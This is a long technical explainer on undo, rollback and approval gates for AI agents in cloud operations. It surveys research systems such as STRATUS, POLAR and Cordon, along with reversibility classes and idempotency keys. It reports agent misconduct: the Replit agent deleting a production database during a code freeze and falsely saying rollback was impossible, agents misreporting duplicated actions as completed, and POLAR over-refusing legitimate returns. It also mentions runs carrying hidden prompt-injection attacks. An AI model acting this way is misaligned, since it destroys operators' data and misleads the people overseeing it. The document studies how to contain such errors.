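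Other calls have side effects that never enter the log. Suppose the shop has two web servers and an auto-scaling rule, which tells AWS the minimum number to keep running. The agent raises the minimum from two to four, and AWS starts two more servers. The log contains only the rule change, and reversing that change lowers the minimum to two but leaves four servers running. A full undo also has to remove the two servers AWS added, and it has to lower the minimum first, or AWS will replace them.

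Weber and colleagues therefore used a planner, a type of search program that predates language models. It takes the current state, the desired state and what each API call requires and changes, then looks for a sequence of calls that leads from the current state to the desired one. It also prepares backup plans in case a call fails. Practical cases needed at most 20 steps, and carrying out a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds. The search can become very slow for large systems. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020) addressed this by splitting the search into parallel parts and improving the plan until time ran out, so an operator could accept a worse plan to get it sooner.

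### Checking for an undo in advance

The same planner can look for a way to undo an action before anyone runs it. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) built a checker that considers the states an action could start in and every state it could produce. Wada and Weber (2016) formally define undoability in their patent on the method, *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*. An action is undoable in a state *s* if, for every state *s*′ that it could produce, some plan leads from *s*′ back to *s*.

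Weber and colleagues checked a model of AWS with 35 actions by solving 1,330 planning problems in 11.0 seconds. The result holds until someone changes the model, so an agent would not have to wait 11 seconds before each command. An operator can also check one action against only the current state. This check is less strict because it ignores situations that may never arise, but it has to query the cloud each time.

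Many ordinary actions would fail the check if everything had to return exactly as it was. A machine that stops and starts again may come back with a different address. Administrators therefore choose which properties must be restored. Someone who resizes a group of web servers can usually ignore their creation times. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, relaxed the test further by checking whether an operator can always get back to a state "at-least-as-good" as the original.

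The 11-second check relied on several simplifications. The model already included pseudo-deletes, left out a few properties and assumed that failures no API call can repair would not happen. Wada and Weber give the example of a new resource that stays in the "initializing" state indefinitely and does not respond to any further calls. The model also described how resources fit together but not what they contained. The wrapper could have saved the shop's orders volume from deletion, but it could not have restored rows that an agent deleted from the database on that volume.

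The 2013 system only warned users about to run an irreversible operation. The patent describes a mode that blocks such an operation or replaces it, for example with a pseudo-delete. A warning may be enough for an administrator who has a good reason to continue. It is weaker protection against an agent, since written rules did not stop the one at PocketOS.

### What refusal costs

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, applied the strict rule to language-model agents. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It relies on a handwritten list of each tool's possible inverses and on the current contents of the database. Each reversing step gets a score:

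| How the step reverses the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | *w* |
| Inverse that works only under some condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation with some loss, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| No inverse, or an effect on the outside world | 0 |

Here *w* is the list author's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1. A sequence's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80. A sequence with steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855 and passes. If it also has to reverse an action that has already affected an outsider, it scores 0 and POLAR refuses the action.

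The tests used simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, so they provide little direct evidence about infrastructure. Across six models and the three businesses, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations. The airline score for Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but the retail score for the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR refused that model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, although a return is often what the customer wants.

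Even the gains may have little to do with undo. Kang and colleagues tried a version whose list contained no usable inverses for airline bookings, so it refused almost every change. This version gained 0.087 points with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak model may do better when something stops it from acting. POLAR also never ran its recovery sequences to see whether they worked, and the task score does not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

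### Actions that have to run anyway

An agent that could never send an e-mail or make a payment would be of limited use, so several designs postpone such actions instead of banning them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent edit a separate copy of the files and put outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. Nothing leaves the outbox until the software has checked the whole task. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a password, summarises them and posts the summary to a staff chat. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak the password. Cordon can catch this before the message goes out.

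In 45 test workflows that would have broken a policy, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks adapted from existing tools stopped 14. Once a message has left the outbox, though, Cordon can only record it and help compensate for its effects. Postponing outside requests also doesn't suit an agent that needs the reply to choose its next step.

When several agents share a system, Lyu and colleagues' software refuses an agent's unrecoverable call until every agent ahead of it has committed, so that no earlier agent's rollback can undermine the call. The software then tells the waiting agent that it may proceed.

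*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) restricts an operations agent to seven actions: restart a service, steer traffic away from it, bring traffic back, cut off a failing dependency, limit requests, change capacity, or return to an earlier configuration. Each action has an inverse, a compensation or a way to repeat it safely. The software blocks anything irreversible unless a human operator authorises it separately.

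These limits cut agent-caused harm from 77 to 4 percent in simulation. On a running test system, the figure was zero, compared with 90 percent for agents that could issue any command. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of undo from that of the short menu of allowed actions, which excludes destructive database changes. Waiting for the language model could also lengthen outages in services that restart quickly by themselves.

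### How STRATUS runs a repair

STRATUS applies the rule to four language-model agents that together repair failing cloud systems without human help. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The mitigation agent makes changes, and the undo agent reverses them.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score. For a system in state *s*, the score is

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × |*A*| + *w*₂ × |*V*| + *w*₃ × |*L*|,

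where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service promises, such as a response time that the operator guarantees, and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers that express how much each problem matters. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

A repair is a transaction with three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state as a checkpoint.
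2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS compares the scores. If the new one is no higher, it commits the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

In an example with invented weights, each alert adds 1 to the score, each broken promise adds 2 and each unhealthy machine adds 5. The shop's checkout is failing, with four alerts, one broken promise and one unhealthy machine, so the score is 4 + 2 + 5 = 11. The agent moves the checkout to other machines. Halfway through, there are seven alerts, two broken promises and still one unhealthy machine, so the score rises to 7 + 4 + 5 = 16. At the end, only one alert and the unhealthy machine remain, so the score is 1 + 5 = 6 and STRATUS commits. If the move had failed and left the score at 16, STRATUS would have gone back to the checkpoint.

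To undo actions, STRATUS keeps a stack of records, each containing a command, the type of resource and the resource's earlier state. The undo agent processes the stack from the latest record to the earliest. This order failed on AWS, but STRATUS restores recorded states instead of running inverse commands. It works on Kubernetes, which continually adjusts the running system to match a stored description. When the undo agent restores the old description, Kubernetes determines the steps needed to match it.

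STRATUS replaces or refuses any command that has no undo. If the agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead, and the undo agent can move it back. STRATUS refuses other commands outright, such as deleting a namespace. It also rejects chains of shell commands, because nobody can check in advance every combination that a model might write.

### The no-regression guarantee

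Chen and colleagues prove that these transactions never leave the system worse off than when STRATUS first detected the failure. They call this "Transactional No-Regression", and it rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system, and no reading agent affects the severity score.
- The undo restores the checkpoint exactly.
- No transaction has more than 20 commands.

Let *b* be the severity when STRATUS detects the failure. The claim is that μ(*s*) ≤ *b* in every state *s* between transactions. The proof, by induction, shows that the claim holds at the start and that no step can break it.

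At the start, the severity is *b*, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds in some later state. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If the mitigation agent completes a repair and STRATUS commits it, the severity is no higher than before the repair, so it is still at most *b*. If STRATUS rejects the repair, the undo restores the earlier state, whose severity was at most *b*. Every next step preserves the claim, so it holds throughout.

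The limit of 20 commands is meant to bound how long the system can remain in the middle of a repair, and it plays no part in this argument. Chen and colleagues chose the number after testing the GPT-4o version with different limits. It solved no problems with a limit of 3 steps and about 54 percent with a limit of 10, with little further gain above 15.

The guarantee also does not ensure a repair. An agent could make 10 useless changes, each leaving the severity unchanged, and STRATUS would commit all of them.

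### Whether undo helped

To measure the value of undo, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of STRATUS, all using GPT-4o, on repair problems from two benchmarks. The benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, inject faults into small working cloud systems.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | Average time | ITBench, 18 problems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 solved (69.2%) | 812 s | 9 solved (50%) | 1,721 s |
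| Retry without undo | 3 solved (23.1%) | 1,222 s | 9 solved (50%) | 1,712 s |
| No retry | 2 solved (15.4%) | 73 s | 2 solved (11.1%) | 267 s |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless the agent first returned the system to its starting state. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs damage the system further, so each new attempt starts from a worse position. Undoing the damage first was also faster than retrying from the damaged state. But the full version still took more than three times as long as the best competing agent, which solved 6 of the 13 problems in 223 seconds on average, and the extra minutes matter during a real outage.

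The result depends on six problems. By Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent, chance alone would put the undo version at least that far ahead about 2 percent of the time. That makes a real benefit likely on this benchmark, but we can't tell from 13 problems how large it would be elsewhere. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a stronger model may make fewer repairs that need undoing.

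On ITBench, undo made no difference to the number of problems solved, mostly because of the benchmark itself. In eight problems, restarting the affected program removed the injected fault, so STRATUS restarted programs one by one until the alerts cleared. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. STRATUS could also correct many of its own mistakes without undo. For example, when it specified a software image that did not exist, the error was obvious and it could fix the name on the next attempt.

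Newer results leave the value of undo uncertain. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 problems, with safeguards against tricks such as the restart loop. They ran both STRATUS and Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's undo system, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some runs they added noise, meaning brief, minor faults unrelated to the main one.

| Agent | Repaired without noise | Repaired with noise |
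|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's 78.5 percent repair rate, the highest in their tests, but they did not run STRATUS without that feature. Claude Code came within three points of that rate and did much better with noise. Undo therefore doesn't seem necessary for a high repair rate when the model is stronger.

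Part of the drop may occur because retries take time. When its first diagnosis was wrong, STRATUS made an average of 3.8 repair attempts without noise but only 1.6 with it, and it often reached the 30-minute limit. Repair rates also don't measure the guarantee's main purpose, which is to keep failed repairs from leaving the system worse than before. A failure counts the same whether the agent returns the system to its earlier state or leaves it badly damaged.

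### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only the states between transactions. In one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, a repair shuts down every copy of a service, installs a faulty version and starts three copies. The severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. They call the intermediate states hidden, meaning that other agents don't see them, but the service's users do. A limit of 20 commands doesn't help much if the first one takes the checkout offline. Bindschaedler found in records from Alibaba that restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and as many as 177.

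The severity score also measures the system's health, not what the operator has lost. Suppose an alert warns that the shop's disk is almost full, and the agent clears space by deleting old orders from the database. The alert stops, the score falls and STRATUS commits the change. Replacing file deletions with moves doesn't help if the agent deletes rows through the database's own commands. STRATUS would have to recognise those commands as destructive, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

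Noise can also cause the commit rule to give the wrong result. If an unrelated alert appears during a good repair, the score may rise and STRATUS may undo the repair. If an unrelated alert clears, the lower score may hide new damage. The proof also assumes that the system's state doesn't change while agents only read, but a memory leak can worsen an outage even when no agent is doing anything.

The assumption of an exact undo is the hardest to meet. Chen and colleagues say a perfect undo for every change is difficult in practice, particularly when a program has internal state or has already contacted someone outside. They expect to have to compensate for such changes, but their proof requires an undo to restore the original state. An action can therefore have an undo on STRATUS's list and still not be covered by the guarantee.

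The single-writer assumption holds only among STRATUS's own agents. Its lock keeps the mitigation and undo agents from working at the same time, but it doesn't stop an engineer, an automatic scaler or a customer placing an order from changing the system. Bindschaedler's design lets several repairs run in parallel by locking only the services that each one touches, and it checks that a repair's starting conditions still hold before committing. Those locks also don't restrict anyone who doesn't use them, so an undo could still reverse an engineer's emergency fix, just as a Terraform plan can.

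## Whether a promised undo restores the system

STRATUS's no-regression proof assumes that an undo restores the checkpoint exactly. The case for snapshots, deletion delays and staged rollouts relies on the looser assumption that anyone who still has the old state can go back to it. Keeping a snapshot where the agent can't delete it helps, but production keeps changing after a mistake, and an undo is itself a production operation that can fail, stop halfway or run twice.

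### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration are a full record, the authority to write it back and no outside involvement. An action can meet one and fail the others. If an agent removes a firewall rule, for example, the audit log may contain every detail of the rule, but the agent may lack permission to recreate it.

The researchers sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples in the last column are invented.

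| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | List the shop's volumes |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three requirements met | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Reserve a server that has a small cancellation fee |
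| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Publish customers' addresses |

An action's most serious effect determines its class, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. An operator can lower an edit of a private file to R1 by saving a copy, but only if the save succeeds before the edit runs. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi's software assigns classes and checks for confirmation of the save, but it doesn't restore anything. They ran separate experiments to see whether typical restores work.

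### Restores that erase later work

In the file tests, an agent edited a text file after saving a copy, and in some cases a colleague then edited the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and all four gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Three-way merge |
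|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

In all eight cases where the colleague had edited the file after the agent, restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. Differences between the original and the agent's version are the agent's edits, and differences between the agent's version and the current file are someone else's. The merge removes the agent's edits and keeps the others. If the two overlap, a person has to decide.

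Suppose that at noon the shop's agent mistakenly cuts the checkout's time limit from 30 seconds to 3, and at one o'clock an engineer adds a new payment company to the same settings file. Restoring the copy saved just before the agent's change corrects the time limit but removes the payment company, so customers who use it can't pay. A check that only compares the file with the saved copy would still report success, because the two match.

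Waghmare and Sufi saw the same thing happen in SQLite, a small database program. They had an agent create a table, added a row to it on someone else's behalf, and then undid the agent's work by dropping the table. This returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. Brown and Patterson's mail server avoided this kind of loss by replaying users' later actions after the rewind.

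A narrower undo worked better. The database tool made each change permanent before it reported back, so a later `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to reverse. The researchers instead saved the old value and wrote it back on the condition that nobody had changed the row since. If an agent had wrongly raised a mug's price from 12 to 15, the equivalent command would be:

```
UPDATE products SET price = 12
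WHERE id = 7 AND price = 15;
```

If someone has since set the price to 14, the command matches no rows and leaves the newer price unchanged. In the tests, this kind of update restored the target and kept later edits to other rows.

Waghmare and Sufi made all their edits one at a time. They did not test what happens when a colleague saves a file between the check and the restore, which could easily happen in production.

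### Undo commands that leave something behind

Even when nobody else is working on the system, a documented undo can fail to restore part of its state. In Git, the usual way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is a "soft reset". This worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the branch and files but not the markers that record an unfinished merge. An agent that then committed again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the merged branch. The researchers had provisionally put Git's commit tool in R1, and this result shows that the label needs a condition.

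The reset also goes back a fixed number of commits from the latest one. When a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place.

In SQLite, the undo left a smaller trace. Creating a table with an automatic counter also creates an internal table to store the counter, and dropping the original table leaves the internal one behind, empty. Most users would not care, but the undo compensates for the change without restoring the database to its exact earlier state.

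Recovery can also depend on the program that carries out the command. In tests, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box after the tab was closed, but Safari did not. None of the three restored an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor. Labeling "close tab" as simply reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

### Built-in hints and approval counts

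Many agents connect to tools through a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A supplier can attach hints to each tool, for example that it only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found that they differed for 118, about a quarter. The hints can't express compensation, so they misplaced all 13 R2 tools in the comparison.

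An operator who relied on the hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the researchers' labels required. Ten of these had a read-only hint and an R4 label. The operator would also have asked for approval for 41 tools that did not need it according to the labels.

The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the hint is wrong. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings, and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft. Of the 31 tools labeled R1, Sufi kept one in R1 and moved 30 to higher classes. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count side effects such as automatic notifications, which outsiders may see. Until the researchers settle that, an R1 label is weak grounds for letting an agent act alone.

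They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs to count how often various approval rules would have paused the agent. The runs came from two test suites of office and customer-service tasks, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of them, the data the agent read contained instructions hidden by an attacker. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of these successes to a particular action.

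| Approval rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask by class, and before sending anything out once the agent has read data | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with saved copies of private files | 29 | 1,903 |

The class-based rule caught 11 more attacks than asking before every write, but required nine more approval requests. It caught those 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reads, the rule caught 18 attacks in total.

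Saving copies removed just one request from the ordinary runs, because those runs contained almost no qualifying private file edits. An operations agent that edits settings files all day might avoid far more requests. The replay also can't show what would have happened after a pause, because it only counted calls in old records.

All these experiments used test files and databases on a local machine, and the researchers chose the cases to test particular claims. The results show that a restore can lose later work, but not how often it does.

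### Calls whose result is unknown

An undo usually consists of further API calls, and any of them can time out. Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund $40 to a customer it charged twice, and the connection drops before the bank confirms the transfer. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have made the transfer but its reply was lost, or the transfer may still be in progress. The agent gets the same error message in all three cases. Repeating the request is correct if the first one never arrived, but otherwise the customer receives $80.

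*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's schema. Each task was run in pairs. In one run everything worked, and in the other the server made a change but the agent never received confirmation. Agents succeeded in 83.5 percent of the normal runs. In pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7 percent of the time.

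The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the software around them controlled retries. The simplest version of this software repeated any failed call up to three times without checking whether the first attempt had worked, and 53 percent of those trials produced a duplicate. The low recovery rate therefore reflects blind retrying more than the models' judgement. Recovery was still only 21.5 percent when Sah and colleagues ran the same simple retry with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

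An idempotency key solves most of this problem. The sender attaches the key, a unique label, to a request, and a server that supports keys carries out that request only once, however many times it arrives. Only three of the 12 tasks used such a server. With keys attached wherever possible, the recovery rate for the two newer models was 33.2 percent. When the researchers added server support to all 12 tasks, the rate rose to 97.2 percent, with no duplicates.

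The moment of the failure also matters. On four tasks, the researchers interrupted the newer models before, during and after the change:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat with a key, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the result, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Partial changes were the hardest to repair. Checking first worked for a cloud deployment, because the agent's software could detect that the new service already existed and continue. It failed on the other three tasks. In Git, for example, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked the next one. Knowing that a change is half finished doesn't help much without a safe way to finish or reverse it. Sah and colleagues did not test failures in the middle of an undo, which could also leave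 a system in neither its old state nor its new one.

### Why checking first is not always enough

Capable models do much better when they can choose how to respond. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told agents to perform every action exactly once and then disrupted their calls. When a confirmation was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of cases because they usually checked before repeating it. But when the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56 percent of cases.

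Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out an action happening twice. Suppose an agent always completes its task within *T* minutes when a request has failed. It must then resend the failed request before *T* runs out. If the original request is merely slow and takes effect after *T*, every check until then gives the same result as a real failure, so the agent resends the request and the action happens twice.

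Waiting longer helps if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, but few do. In tests with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16 percent of cases and lengthened the average task to 50 minutes. With keys available on every call, duplicates occurred in 8 percent of cases and tasks took about a minute.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. None of the 432 repeated requests that kept the original key caused a duplicate. Both requests with a new key did, as did 68 percent of the 56 whose first attempt had no key. A language model rewrites its request each time and may alter the key, for example by adding "-retry1". Ordinary software outside the model can create and reuse the key more safely. The same software can protect an undo if the service also accepts keys for the reversing calls.

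### The Replit deletion

An agent can also be wrong about whether an undo exists. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database after SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not roll back the deletion. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

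The agent also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, according to a post by Lemkin quoted in the AI Incident Database. But the rollback worked, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among those a rollback reverses.

According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" the claim and that the company had since made the agent search its documentation before answering. Replit's chief executive also announced automatic separation of test and production databases. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

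Someone who believes such an answer may give up on data that still exists, or let a retention period expire while rebuilding it by hand. Agents also make the opposite error. In Li's main experiment, they reported the task as completed in 90 percent of cases where they had duplicated something. Before relying on either kind of report, an operator can ask the provider for a list of snapshots and restore one to a separate volume to test the undo without touching production.

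According to the guide, Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Restoring a whole file has the same drawback.

### Restoring an agent that still has the wrong plan

Restoring a system repairs the damage but may leave its cause in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed agent runs to the original error. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

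An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next step but kept working from the same false assumption. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks in test environments, so the proportions may differ for operations agents. A language model also classified the errors without a human check.

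The same pattern could undo a restore in production. If Railway had restored PocketOS's volume within minutes and the agent had still treated the volume as part of the test environment, the agent could have deleted it again. Whoever restores the data also has to stop the agent, correct what it was told, or revoke the credential it used.

### Repairing forward

Engineers can also leave a faulty change in place and release another that corrects it, which they call rolling forward or fixing forward. The usual advice is to roll back first, since this can restore service before anyone understands the fault. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends returning automatically to a known good state when a test fails, to shorten recovery.

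But rolling back a faulty change can also remove newer fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program). They argue that the risk grows as AI speeds up development, because dozens of other changes may follow a fault before anyone discovers it.

Suppose a team releases 20 changes a day, evenly spread, and discovers a fault after six hours. A rollback also removes five later changes. If one change in 20 is an important fix, the chance of losing at least one is

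1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

At 80 changes a day, the rollback removes 20 later changes, and the chance rises to 64 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a policy that suited a slower team may stop working.

Besides feature flags, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend having AI write and release a small patch, but they give no results for such patches. A patch that an AI writes during an outage is another untested change, and it may come from the same kind of model that caused the fault. Microsoft advises teams to put emergency fixes through all their usual quality checks, but with much shorter waits between stages.

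Microsoft warns that rolling back a program can be dangerous after a database schema change, because the old version may not work with the new data. It also defines the "last known good" state as the last healthy state of the whole system, which is not necessarily the previous version of the program. For example, restoring a settings file from before Railway's October break-in would bring back tokens that Railway has since cancelled, so the configuration would no longer work.

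A rollback is usually better when the change is recent, little has happened since, and the old version still works with the current data. Cloudflare was in roughly this position in November 2025, when its engineers ended the outage by sending out an older copy of the bot-detection file. Repairing forward is better when the old state no longer fits or later work is too valuable to lose. Microsoft's engineers had to repair forward in November 2026 because the faulty update was more than three months old.

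It is often best to reverse only the faulty change and keep everything after it, as the three-way merge did. This requires a record of what the agent changed. In IT Brew's article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends giving critical tasks to scripts that write an "undo file", which describes either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

A snapshot can serve the same purpose if nobody restores it over the live system. Suppose the shop's agent deletes 10,000 old orders just after the noon snapshot, and the staff notice at three. They can restore the snapshot to a new volume, copy only the missing orders back into the live database, and keep the 600 orders that have come in since noon. If the copying goes wrong, they can try again from the snapshot.

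## When an agent should be required to prepare an undo

Even an undo that can fail or erase later work is usually better than none, but preparing one takes time and money. Designers and operators disagree about when an undo is worth preparing and who should enforce a requirement to prepare one.

### Five answers

The strictest rule is that an agent should always prepare an undo. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, requires the system, before any destructive action, to save enough state for a rollback. It argues that advance checks will sometimes miss a bad action, so something has to limit the damage afterwards. The requirement covers only what the system controls. For irreversible actions that reach outsiders, such as sending an e-mail, the design calls for human approval.

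A platform can apply this rule without relying on the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. YoloFS protects files on a user's own machine. For cloud disks, the closest equivalent is a default deletion delay like Railway's.

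Others would decide by the class of action. Waghmare and Sufi's default gate requires approval for actions in classes R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the operator's own rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Its gate then blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. An operator can read and audit a list of action classes, but the list will block harmless work if the classes are too coarse and be hard to maintain if they are too fine.

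Fixed classes also don't account for current conditions, so Google adds a judgement of live risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of "draining a cell", which stops the load balancer from sending traffic to one part of the system. This may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk when regional traffic peaks.

Many agents ask for human approval but don't prepare an undo. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, the only alternative to human approval is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Approval, like a preview, can make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

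Finally, an operator can leave the decision to the agent. Many people do this, though few defend it in print. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 40 percent of the survey respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring. A capable agent may know that a file is disposable and avoid wasting time on a copy that a fixed rule would require. But if the agent mistakes a production disk for a test copy, it will also judge a snapshot unnecessary.

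### A decision rule

The choice can be made by comparing losses. As before, *p* is the chance that the operation is a mistake, *C* is the loss without an undo and *c* is the loss with one. Let *q* be the chance that the undo works, which requires someone to notice the mistake in time and the restore to succeed.

As with a deletion delay, the expected loss is *p* × *C* without preparation and *p* × [*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *C*] with it. The difference is the benefit of preparing, so an agent should prepare an undo when

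*p* × *q* × (*C* − *c*) > cost of preparing + cost of delay.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to repair the orders database, and the repair has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. That would cost the shop $500,000 without a snapshot and $5,000 with one. The snapshot costs $20, takes three minutes and always works. The benefit is 0.01 × 1 × $495,000 = $4,950. Whether that is enough depends on what the three minutes cost:

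| Situation | Benefit | Total cost | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop running normally | $4,950 | $20 | Yes |
| Outage costing $1,000 a minute | $4,950 | $3,020 | Yes |
| Outage costing $2,000 a minute | $4,950 | $6,020 | No |
| Outage costing $1,000 a minute, *q* = 0.6 | $2,970 | $3,020 | No |

These figures are invented, but they show why always preparing an undo is a good default for routine operations. When nobody is waiting, the downside of taking a snapshot is tiny compared with its benefit. The default stops being right only when the delay would be very harmful or the undo is unreliable.

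The rule treats every dollar as equally important, which may not suit a small business. If losing $500,000 would close the business, the owner might sensibly pay $6,020 to remove a 1 percent chance of that loss, for the same reason people buy insurance.

### How uncertain the chance of error is

Operators rarely know *p*, but outside an emergency a rough estimate is enough. In the example, a $20 snapshot is worth taking if more than about one repair in 25,000 goes wrong. During an outage costing $1,000 a minute, the threshold rises to about 0.6 percent, and at $2,000 a minute it is about 1.2 percent. An operator who can say only that *p* is between 0.3 and 3 percent can't tell whether the snapshot is worth taking in either outage.

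Collections of incidents don't help much in deciding when to require an undo. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data-security company Cyera. They sorted the reports with a language model, reviewed the results by hand and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, they say, an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker. Deletion and destruction of code was the largest group of harms, with 65 cases.

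The 188 cases are a vendor's collection of published reports. They are good evidence that agents delete things they shouldn't, but they can't be used to estimate *p* because nobody knows how many operations agents carried out without incident. The categories also add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when coding agents were spreading quickly. Wider use could explain that rise even if each agent was making fewer mistakes. Their account of PocketOS also describes some data as permanently lost, although Railway recovered it.

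Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly permanent. Their collection has the same limitation, though. People are more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share is probably lower.

An operator can learn more by testing its own agent, although rare errors take many tests to measure. An agent with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting all 300 of 300 test cases right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 50 cases is therefore weak evidence of whether the error rate *p* is 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

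### When waiting does the harm

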